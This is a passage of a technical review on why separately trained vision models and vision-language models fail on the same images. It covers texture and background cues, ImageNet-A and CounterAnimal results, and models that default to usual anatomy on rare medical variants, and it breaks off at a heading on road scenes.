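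The rankings also suggest that shared cues are common. Of the 630 spurious features that Wang and colleagues identified, 63.8% were a genuine part of another class. For example, a car body is a spurious cue for "car wheel" but essential to several classes of car. Accuracy for "car wheel" was 54 points lower on photographs where the body was prominent than on those where it was not. Some of these errors are due to missing labels. In the five classes where cues hurt accuracy most, 80% of the photographs with the strongest cues contained several kinds of object, compared with 8% of those with the weakest.

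### Texture as a shared cue

A shortcut can be a surface pattern as well as a separate object like a feeder. Researchers have long suspected that networks trained on ImageNet depend too much on texture. If they do, any photograph whose textures are typical of the wrong class could mislead many of them.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, noticed that the ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 labels "honeycomb" have similar textures, though they show unrelated objects. They gave networks 362,880 artificial pictures of pure texture in 56 categories, such as "striped" and "woven", and recorded which objects the networks predicted. ResNet-50 labelled more than 25,000 of these pictures, about 7%, with at least 96% confidence, which shows that texture alone can produce a confident answer.

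Hoak and colleagues then assigned a texture to each ImageNet-A photograph. In more than 90% of cases, this texture differed from the most common texture of the true class, and in up to 60% it matched the most common texture of the class the network had wrongly chosen. Results were similar for eight networks, including DenseNets, Inception and ConvNeXt. They conclude that texture bias explains natural adversarial examples.

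This conclusion is too strong, because they inferred a photograph's texture from the network's own output. They counted a photograph as honeycombed if the network's output for it resembled its usual output for honeycombed textures. A photograph that the network mistakes for a honeycomb will therefore usually be counted as honeycombed, whatever caused the mistake. Ten students who checked ordinary ImageNet photographs chose the same texture as the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The method does better than chance, but it is too unreliable to support a figure of 90%.

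#### The dispute over texture bias

The idea of texture bias comes in large part from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, which used pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while networks mostly named the texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture in 70% to 80% of trials. But the texture in these pictures also fills the background. Masking the background texture shifted ordinary networks towards shape about as much as training on stylized pictures had shifted networks on the original test.

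Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that such a test shows which cue a network follows when cues conflict, not which one it needs for ordinary pictures. They removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the share of original accuracy kept by each network and by a group of 20 people.

| | Texture smoothed | Cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled | Cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled |
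|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, which the finer grid destroys.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may remove more information about the class than smoothing does. They measured how well simple image statistics still separated the 16 classes after each alteration, and compared alterations that reduced this separability equally. They also replaced shuffling with a warp that bends the picture without cutting it. All five convolutional networks they tested then lost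 more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that these networks do rely more on texture than on shape.

The choice of filter may explain part of the disagreement. Burgert and colleagues smoothed texture with a filter that largely preserves edges, while Jiang, Luo and colleagues used an ordinary blur, which also softens outlines. On a measure of how well edges survive, where 1 means no change, the edge-preserving filter scored about 0.86 and the blur, at a typical setting, scored 0.57. A network that depends on local outlines would therefore also perform worse on the blurred images.

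Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often could not recognise the textures in the 2019 pictures. The researchers made new pictures that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the old pictures and 0.49 with the new ones. However, the new test takes its shapes from classes that people know by shape and its textures from classes they know by texture, so it measures whether a network can use each cue when that cue is distinctive, not which cue misleads it in a cluttered photograph.

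These experiments don't settle whether "texture" or "local shape" is the better name, but both describe small-scale detail, which several separately trained networks depend on more than people do. The two ResNet-50s in the table also show that training data aren't the only influence. They share a design and a training set, but the one trained with a modern recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy after fine shuffling. None of these studies counted how often texture causes two networks to fail on the same photograph, so its share of joint failures is unknown.

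### Shortcuts in models that answer questions

Vision-language models (VLMs), which answer in text when given pictures and text, have similar shortcuts. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) asked three VLMs whether a given object was present in photographs where an object detector had not found it. They first generated pictures designed to elicit a false "yes", then used these to search the web for similar real photographs. For 380 kinds of object, they found more than 950,000 photographs that produced this error, in over 19,000 groups of similar scenes. One model reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. They report that the errors transferred to seven other VLMs not used in the search. Because the detector sometimes misses objects, a few of the apparent errors may be correct answers.

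*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs with and without a likely cue. Meta's Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on a set of everyday scenes fell from 88.0% to 67.6% when the cues were absent. These averages probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers tried up to 32 cues for each object and reported the one with the largest gap. All five models showed substantial gaps, and telling a model about the cue in the prompt did not help much. The part of the model that processes the picture showed the bias on its own, so the language part cannot be the only source.

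## Models trained on web-scale data: higher scores and new shared errors

Most of the networks that failed on the same photographs in the earlier cases were trained on ImageNet. If gaps in ImageNet caused these shared failures, models trained on larger and more varied data should avoid many of them.

CLIP, the web-trained model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training moves each picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, researchers write a sentence such as "a photo of a dragonfly" for every class and choose the one whose numbers are closest to the picture's. They call this zero-shot classification because the model hasn't been trained on labelled examples for the test. Its training data may still include many pictures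 of dragonflies, and possibly the test photograph itself.

Researchers usually test models that learned without captions, such as DINOv3, with a linear probe. They freeze the network and train a single layer on top, typically on ImageNet, to turn its features into labels. Scores from the two methods are not directly comparable, because the added layer can pick up ImageNet's shortcuts. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP lost much of its advantage on photographs without the usual cue after they trained such a layer on ImageNet.

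### ImageNet-A scores since CLIP

All the scores below are zero-shot. Taesiri and colleagues measured CLIP's scores, and the others come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a family of models from Meta. Bolya, Huang and colleagues ran Google's SigLIP models themselves where the developers had not published a score.

| Year | Model | Parameters in the image network | Picture width in pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
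|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.3 billion | 224 | 71.3% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 1.0 billion | 576 | 90.2% |
| 2023 | SigLIP-L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 76.5% |
| 2023 | LiT-22B | 21.7 billion | 224 | 90.1% |
| 2024 | EVA-18B | 17.5 billion | 336 | 88.9% |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2-L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 84.3% |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2-g | 1.1 billion | 384 | 90.5% |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 89.0% |
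| 2025 | Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 92.6% |

For comparison, DeiT-base, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, scored 28%. Most of the rise came by 2022, when CoCa, trained on a private Google collection, passed 90%. The best score has grown by only about two points since. Small models have improved more. Perception Encoder L is about the same size as CLIP ViT-L/14 and makes fewer than half as many errors.

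The newer scores are slightly inflated because Bolya and colleagues tried two ways of fitting each picture into a square, cropping to the middle or squashing the whole picture, and reported the better result for each model and test set.

### Why the scores rose

Web collections show objects in more poses and places than ImageNet does. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, tested how much the choice of pictures matters. They started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and trained the same kind of model on different selections from them. One selection balanced the kinds of things shown, and another favoured pictures that resembled existing research datasets. Compared with unselected pictures, the balanced selection raised accuracy by 2.0 points on ObjectNet, the set of household objects in unusual positions, and by 0.6 points on ImageNet. The selection resembling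 research datasets raised it by 0.4 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet. This suggests that variety helps with unusual views in particular, although the differences are small and ObjectNet is a different test from ImageNet-A.

Training on more pictures does not always lead to a higher score on ImageNet-A. The smallest SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models have the same size and picture width, and both learned from 10 billion pictures, yet they score 45.1% and 55.0%. The smallest Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion and scores 62.4%. On ordinary ImageNet, all three are within about two points of one another. Part of the Perception Encoder's lead probably comes from learning to imitate the outputs of a larger model, Perception Encoder G. The larger model learned from the same 5.4 billion pictures and scores 30 points higher, though it also takes pictures twice as wide. A network apparently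 needs enough capacity to make use of varied data.

Higher resolution explains at most a few points of the improvement. When EVA-18B's input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, its score on ImageNet-A rose from 87.3% to 88.9%, while its score on ordinary ImageNet hardly changed. Bolya and colleagues added a final training stage at 336 pixels without increasing total computation, which raised the average over six test sets, including ImageNet-A, by 1.4 points. But LiT-22B scores 90.1% at 224 pixels, the same width as ResNet-50's input, so a high score doesn't require higher resolution. This agrees with the zoom experiments, in which enlarging the middle of the picture helped ImageNet-trained networks but not CLIP.

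It is hardest to rule out the possibility that models saw the test pictures during training. ImageNet-A has been public since 2019, and its photographs come from Flickr, iNaturalist and web searches, so a web-scale collection could include them, possibly with captions naming the animals. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research that found test sets of this kind in CLIP's training data, and they warn that such sets may make CLIP look better than it is. Finding test pictures in the training data does not show how much they raised the score. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the pictures and close copies of them, then retrain the model.

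Some of the improvement clearly has causes other than training on the test photographs. Bolya and colleagues trained their largest model further on 22 million captioned videos, which are unlikely to contain ImageNet-A's photographs, and its ImageNet-A score rose from 91.2% to 92.6%. They also improved the training method while keeping the same 2.3 billion pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet-A then rose faster with model size. This result is weaker evidence, because larger models can also memorise more.

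### What the rise implies

The high scores make it unlikely that most ImageNet-A photographs were inherently unreadable. LiT-22B correctly labels nine out of ten of them from images no sharper than those given to ResNet-50. Even if overlap with its training data inflated that score, that overlap would not affect the original estimate that people could label about 90% of the photographs. The older networks must therefore have failed on the same photographs largely because they shared limitations, probably low capacity and narrow training data.

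Accuracy scores alone do not show whether two models miss the same photographs. Perception Encoder G misses about 555 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, and SigLIP 2-g misses about 713. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 53. The actual overlap is probably much larger, because Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 433 of the official labels are wrong, and two good models will tend to contradict the same wrong labels. Contradicting a wrong label is not a real failure, so the remaining errors on ImageNet-A are a poor place to look for weaknesses that the best models share.

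### CounterAnimal: the usual animal in an unusual place

Wang, Lin and colleagues argued that ImageNet-A and similar sets reveal the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks because researchers used such networks to build the sets. They built CounterAnimal to look for weaknesses in CLIP instead.

For each of a range of ImageNet animals, they downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand, then labelled the background of each remaining photograph, using labels such as snow, grass or water. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public collection LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal kept, photographs with the highest-accuracy background went into the easy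 group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background went into the hard group. The final set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass, and 88% of vultures against the sky but 42% of those in trees. The bears on grass and vultures in trees belong to the hard group. Unlike ImageNet-A, this group includes photographs the model got right, because the researchers selected whole backgrounds rather than individual failures.

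The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies. It shows how many times more often each model is wrong on the hard group than on the easy one.

| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used for the selection | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's web data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
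| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
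| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Every CLIP model that could classify these animals at all, including those with other designs and training data, did worse on the hard group. The photographs were recent, so most of the older models were probably not trained on them.

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust here, because their accuracy drops less. Models that do equally well on the easy group differ only modestly on the hard group. CLIP ViT-L/14 with OpenAI's data and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both score about 85% on the easy group, then 70% and 75% on the hard group. The DataComp model and ConvNeXt-L both score about 89% on the easy group and are less than two points apart on the hard group. ImageNet-trained models also have an advantage because they learned these exact classes from labelled examples.

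#### Data size, data quality and model size

More data alone made little difference. Training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pictures as LAION-400M, reduced its drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Better data helped more. DataComp-1B has about half as many pictures as LAION-2B, but its developers filtered them more strictly, and training ViT-L/14 on it instead of LAION-2B reduced the drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points. Among models trained on LAION-2B, larger ones also did better, with the drop falling from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14.

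Better CLIP models make fewer mistakes on photographs with either usual or unusual backgrounds. But for most CLIP models, whatever their size or training data, the error rate is still nearly twice as high when the background is unusual.

#### How often the models must fail together

Wang, Lin and colleagues did not count the photographs that several models got wrong, but accuracy in some classes is so low that there must be many. Two ViT-B/32 models that played no part in the selection, one trained by OpenAI and one on LAION-2B, recognised 73% and 72% of water snakes in water, but only 8.6% and 16.0% of those on land. Even if they never got the same photograph right, both must have been wrong on at least 75% of the water snakes on land.

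This is an extreme case, and the class name may contribute to it. Zero-shot classification compares the picture with the words "water snake", so a picture without water may be a weaker match. Many people would also struggle to tell a water snake on land from other snakes.

When the researchers replaced their single sentence with the average of 80 sentences, the drop for the model used to select the photographs shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They infer that their selection was fitted more to the sentence than to the model.

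### Is the background to blame?

If CLIP learned to rely on backgrounds, the easy backgrounds should be common in its training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to the one they had used, and counted the backgrounds in the 100 best matches for each animal. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. Ostriches, for example, appeared on bare ground 30 times and never in water. Some counts are too small to mean much, and for the Arctic fox, grass (the hard background) was slightly more common than snow.

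They also proved, for a simplified case, that learning from captions does not prevent this reliance. Each picture has a label y, which is 1 or −1. An animal feature has mean y and variance σ². A background feature has mean μa and variance s², where a is also 1 or −1 and matches y with probability p. If p is close to 1 and the background signal μ is strong enough, the error rate on pictures whose background contradicts the label is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where

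κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²)

and Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ. A strong background makes κ negative, which pushes the error rate above one half. With σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p near 1, for example, κ is −0.4 and the model is wrong on at least about 66% of such pictures. The proof assumes very simple linear networks. In an experiment with real CLIP models, the researchers fine-tuned them on artificial pictures in which 80% of each class had the same background colour. CLIP's training method gave no meaningful protection compared with ordinary training on labels.

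Two later papers dispute how much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and a larger ViT-H/14, the gap was about 10 and 6 points, respectively, with or without OCCAM. For these models, something about the animals themselves, such as their pose or size, probably makes the hard photographs harder.

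Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16. They hid sets of similar patches, one set at a time, to find which parts of a photograph supported the wrong label, then checked whether those parts lay on the animal or the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard group, but the background caused only about 6% and 7% of these errors, respectively. Most errors across both groups were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

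This method can miss errors caused by the absence of a familiar background. A model that relies partly on snow to recognise polar bears may label one on grass as another kind of bear. Because the model would base that label on the animal's body, the method would count the error as a confusion between similar classes, even though the missing snow caused it. In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 backgrounds each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. The editing may have changed the objects too, but a drop that large is hard to reconcile with backgrounds causing only 7% of errors. Backgrounds therefore probably explain part of the CounterAnimal gap, and a smaller part of it in the strongest models.

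### Old and new cues

Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated their selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. ImageNet-trained models dropped much more on this second set than on the first. ViT-B/16 fell by 18.4 points instead of 10.0, and ConvNeXt-L by 12.7 instead of 7.7. The researchers conclude that CLIP and ImageNet-trained models learn different spurious cues.

Their numbers also suggest that CLIP and ResNet-50 share many cues. If CLIP had its own separate cues, its drops should have been clearly smaller on the set chosen with ResNet-50, but for most CLIP models they hardly changed. ViT-L/14 trained on OpenAI's data dropped by 14.1 points on that set and 15.1 on the set chosen with CLIP, while the DataComp version dropped by 11.8 and 9.4. For the nine animals whose selected backgrounds are listed, the easiest background was the same in both sets for eight, while the hardest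 differed for seven.

Both kinds of model do best when an animal is in its usual surroundings, which both kinds of training data presumably show most often. Web data therefore does not seem to have replaced one set of background cues with another. The two kinds differ more in which unusual surroundings cause errors, so running one of each might catch some errors that two CLIP models would share.

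Other errors do seem to be new. *From What to How* (2025) describes more than 220 weaknesses in CLIP models, found by looking for internal features that contributed more to a class's score than expected. Some involve ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Others involve compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", or writing in the picture. Zero-shot models depend on the wording of class names, which classifiers with fixed numbered labels don't use. Misleading visual cues, including 50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet, affected CLIP less than linear classifiers, but CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names and writing. Larger models and more detailed class descriptions reduced these errors.

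### Models hardened against attacks

Developers sometimes fine-tune CLIP to resist attackers who make tiny changes to pixels. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 audit of 22 vision-language models, found that these hardened models did worse than standard CLIP on the difficult natural photographs in ImageNet-A, scoring 34.17%. SigLIP 2 was the most robust family overall. The audit used one sentence per class and its own selection of models, so the 34.17% isn't directly comparable with the scores since 2021 given above.

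Earlier results are consistent with this. Adversarial training had lowered ResNet-50's already tiny score on ImageNet-A. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models for reliance on spurious cues, and adversarially trained ResNets did worst on photographs without the cues, relative to what their accuracy on photographs with the cues would predict. Adversarial training changes pixels slightly but leaves the setting intact, so a model that resists tiny pixel changes can still depend on a familiar setting.

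Jia and colleagues also looked inside CLIP for the source of the ImageNet-A failures. They switched off its attention heads (the units that decide which parts of a picture to combine) one at a time, but found no consistent group responsible. ImageNet-A photographs activated more of the specialised features that ordinary ImageNet pictures rarely activate. These results suggest that developers could not remove these errors by repairing a single part of the model.

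## Medical images of rare anatomy: models that report the usual body

Most people have five fingers on each hand, two kidneys and a heart whose tip points to the left, and any large collection of medical images will reflect this. The link between feeders and hummingbirds was largely a quirk of ImageNet, and training on other pictures weakened it. But extra kidneys will probably be just as scarce in a different set of medical images, because few people have them.

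In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (December 2025, revised November 2026), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues tested whether VLMs recognise such variants. Even in the revised version, the leading models all date from 2025.

### Matched images of usual and unusual bodies

The researchers collected 200 images from public sources such as Radiopaedia, an online library of radiology cases. Half show atypical anatomy, including extra fingers, a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at one end), organs in mirror-image positions, a thirteenth pair of ribs or a liver that reaches the spleen. A few show uncommon situations rather than malformations, such as a triplet pregnancy. The images cover 20 body regions and seven imaging types: X-ray, CT, MRI, MRI of the blood vessels, ultrasound, fluoroscopy (live X-ray) and ordinary photographs.

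The researchers matched each atypical image with a typical one of the same structure and asked the same question about both, such as how many fingers the hand has. Of the 34 questions, 23 required a count. A model that ignored the images and always gave the usual answer would get every typical image right and every atypical one wrong. For CT and MRI, they chose single slices that were each enough to answer the question. They removed any markings that revealed the answer and shrank large images, but otherwise left the images unaltered.

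The study tested 25 vision-language models from nine developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu (zAI) and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Four were specialised for medicine. Five were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so the 25 models are not all independent.

### How often the wrong answer was the usual one

Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. The table shows three of the leading models. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

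| Model | Accuracy, typical | Accuracy, atypical | Usual answer given on atypical images | Share of errors that were the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% | 93% |

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one of the three best models on atypical images, fell from 67% to 41%. With only 100 atypical images, each of these scores is uncertain by several points, but the gaps are much larger. They also persisted when the researchers repeated the test five times with GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. GPT-5 got every atypical image wrong for 16 of the 34 variants, although some variants had only a few images.

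The fourth column gives the bias rate, a measure Mayer and colleagues took from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). It is useful for studying shared errors because there is nearly always only one usual answer, so two models that both give the usual answer on an atypical image have almost always made the same mistake. (The main exception is the number of adult teeth, where anything from 28 to 32 counts as usual.) Claude gave the usual answer on 69% of the atypical images and Gemini on 50%, so both must have given it on at least 19%. If they had done so independently, the overlap would be about 35%. Mayer and colleagues did not publish the actual overlap, but it is probably above 35% because some variants were much harder than others.

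Some of the questions behind these figures have only two plausible answers, such as which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, so any error is automatically the usual answer. Counting questions are a better test because a model can be wrong in many ways. In a separate experiment on counting questions, the researchers asked two models to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure, then counted the boxes. On atypical images, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number 10% of the time and the usual number 74% of the time, so about four out of five of its errors were still the usual answer. For the largest Qwen3-VL, about three out of five were.

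### Why rarity makes separate models agree

Suppose a variant appears in 1 of every 1,000 scans. In 100,000 scans, 100 patients have it. A model that never reports the variant is right on the other 99,900, so it is 99.9% accurate. A hospital adds another developer's model as a second reader, but that model never reports the variant either and is also 99.9% accurate. The two models agree on every scan and miss the variant in all 100 patients. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about one scan in a million.

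Suppose a third model finds 90 of the 100 patients but also reports the variant in 0.5% of normal scans. That adds about 500 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.5%. A developer who compared the three models by overall accuracy would reject the only one useful for finding the variant. Training that rewards the most frequent correct answer also favors models that miss the variant, even if developers never exchange data or code.

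The usual answer can also be a reasonable guess when the image is hard to read. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a patient has the variant:

odds after seeing the scan = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the visible evidence is in patients with the variant than in others. If the odds of the variant are 1 to 999 before considering the image and the ratio is 200, the odds afterward are 200 to 999, or a probability of about 17%. "Normal" is still the more likely answer, and only evidence with a ratio above 999 would change that. A clear view of six fingers should easily be strong enough, but a model that extracts only a vague impression of a hand will report five. The rarer the variant, the more clearly a model must read the image to avoid this error.

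Half of the test images were atypical, far more than in ordinary practice, so the 28% score is not an estimate of how often a model would err in a hospital. For patients who have one of these variants, however, accuracy on atypical images is the relevant figure.

### Unusual spines: changing only the labels

Mayer and colleagues did not vary how often the models saw each variant in training, so they could not test this mechanism directly. Research on spines comes closer to testing it. Most people have twelve thoracic vertebrae, the ones with ribs, and five lumbar vertebrae below them, but some have one more or one fewer.

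*VERIDAH* (Möller, Schoen and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that label each vertebra in an MRI scan. SpineNetV2 labelled every vertebra correctly in 91.5% of people but found none of the unusual numbers of thoracic vertebrae. TotalSpineSeg was fully correct in 94.2% of people and found 28% of the unusual thoracic counts. About 8% of the people in the test set had an unusual thoracic count, so a program that missed all of them could still have been right about nearly 92% of people. Both programs did better on unusual lumbar counts, finding about 83% of them.

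Möller and colleagues then trained their own program, VERIDAH, on scans with the unusual spines correctly labelled and shown four times as often as the rest. It found 88% of the unusual thoracic counts. When they relabelled the same scans as if everyone had twelve thoracic vertebrae and retrained the program, it found only 33%. The share of people whose vertebrae were all labelled correctly by the program fell much less, from 98.3% to 93.4%. Because the program's design and the scans stayed the same, the labels must have caused most of the difference.

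This experiment tests wrong labels rather than rarity, but the two often go together. Schwing, Schehr and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTSpinoPelvic1K* that TotalSegmentator, a widely used public collection of labelled CT scans, has no label for a sixth lumbar vertebra. When a patient has six, a program trained on it must either merge two vertebrae or shift the labels of the whole spine. Yet almost 10% of the people in Möller and colleagues' MRI data had an unusual number of lumbar vertebrae. For spines, then, part of the reason different models make the same error is how datasets are labelled, which developers can correct.

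Comparing two programs' outputs may not reveal errors on rare anatomy if both programs make the same mistake. *VIBESegmentator* (2024) ran two organ-outlining programs on 1,000 MRI scans and inspected 40 on which their outlines differed unusually widely. Both programs made errors on horseshoe kidneys, and the search found these scans only because the two outlines differed.

### Poor images, weak reading or the wording of the question

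Differences in image quality don't appear to explain the gap between typical and atypical anatomy. Standard measures of image quality were similar for the two groups. Mayer and colleagues also lowered the resolution and contrast of all the images and added noise, and the gap remained at every level of degradation.

Weak image reading is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the models were also wrong on 29% of typical images, and some of their correct answers on those images may have been guesses based on usual anatomy. But weak reading alone would not make errors cluster on one answer.

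Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, separated the two more cleanly. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. These are not natural photographs, so they are evidence only about the mechanism. Across 16 VLMs, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on the altered pictures, the model gave the usual count. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word like "animal" made almost no difference, so seeing the animal must be enough to trigger the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models also directed more attention to those parts when they answered correctly.

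In the same study, the majority answer of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds was correct for 98.9% of the usual pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. A majority vote somewhat overstates how accurate individuals are, but the altered pictures were clearly not hard to count. There is less evidence about human performance on real anatomy. Mayer and colleagues' comparison group was three medical students with little clinical radiology experience, too small and inexperienced a group to show how trained readers perform.

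The wording of questions matters in some tasks. *When Vision-Language Models Look but Don't See* (Bravo, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on questions about positions in endoscopy images. When the questions used anatomical terms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68% on the original images to 46% on rotated ones. It scored 87% when the questions referred only to markers drawn on the image. Anatomical terms may lead the model to answer from memory, but they also make the task harder because the model has to find the organ first. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, 2025) likewise concluded that VLMs answer questions about the relative positions of organs more from prior knowledge than from the image.

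Mayer and colleagues showed that a prompt can strongly change a model's answer. They told three models that an image probably showed atypical anatomy, suggested a specific atypical answer and asked the models to depart from it only on direct evidence from the image. On typical images, where the suggestion was false, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% to 42% and Gemini's from 81% to 43%. A mistaken referral note could therefore mislead several models if they all receive it.

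The shared default also depends on the question. The researchers wrote questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images, such as whether one resuscitation team is enough for a delivery. GPT-5 chose correctly for 89% of atypical cases but only 23% of typical ones, and Gemini and Llama also did better on the atypical cases. All three tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right only when the anatomy was atypical, so combining their answers would mostly have confirmed unnecessary caution.

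### Larger models, warnings and longer reasoning

None of the remedies that Mayer and colleagues tried closed the gap:

- **Size:** They compared five Qwen3-VL models with between 2 billion and 235 billion parameters.
- **Warnings:** They told eight models that the image might show rare anatomy, or to ignore what is common in the population.
- **Reasoning:** They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet three levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy on atypical images varied by at most four points, with no consistent trend.
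- **Examples:** They showed three models one typical and one atypical image with the correct answers before asking the same question about a new image.

The models could also answer "Unsure". None did so on more than 10% of atypical images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never did. An operator could not have relied on the models to flag these cases.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that, on the generated pictures, a warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points and reasoning raised it by only 3.8. Larger models did better in most families. But with reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, still scored 96.9% on the usual pictures and 47.5% on the altered ones.

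### Malformed hearts and the models of late 2026

*CHD-Bench* (Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues, November 2026) is a harder test of newer VLMs, using 247 real CT and MRI scans that cover 38 kinds of congenital heart defect. The models could move through each scan and choose their own views. Gemini 4 Argon did best. On one of the three collections of scans, it found 72% of defects, averaged over the different kinds, compared with 91% for clinicians.

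Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed to name any of the true defects in 22% to 27% of patients who had one. Gemini called only 7% of these patients normal, so reports of the usual heart made up a minority of its failures. More often, the three models confused related defects. The prompt may explain much of this, because it listed the possible defects and asked which were present. When Gemini had to work from a fixed set of views, it called 16% of the patients normal, as one would expect if weaker evidence makes the usual answer more likely.

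The models still did worse on rare defects than on common ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, the three models scored 0.62 to 0.65 on common defects. On rare ones, Gemini scored 0.53 and the other two scored 0.43. Some of the rare defects appeared in only one to three scans, so these scores are uncertain.

Medical training alone did not prevent this error. ClinFusion-8B, a VLM specialised for medicine, called nearly every heart normal. However, it is much smaller than the leading general models and could not choose its own views, so the comparison does not show that medical training is useless. VERIDAH's results suggest that accuracy depends on whether the training data contain enough correctly labelled examples of the variant itself.

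## Road scenes and object detectors: natural conditions that defeat redundant perception

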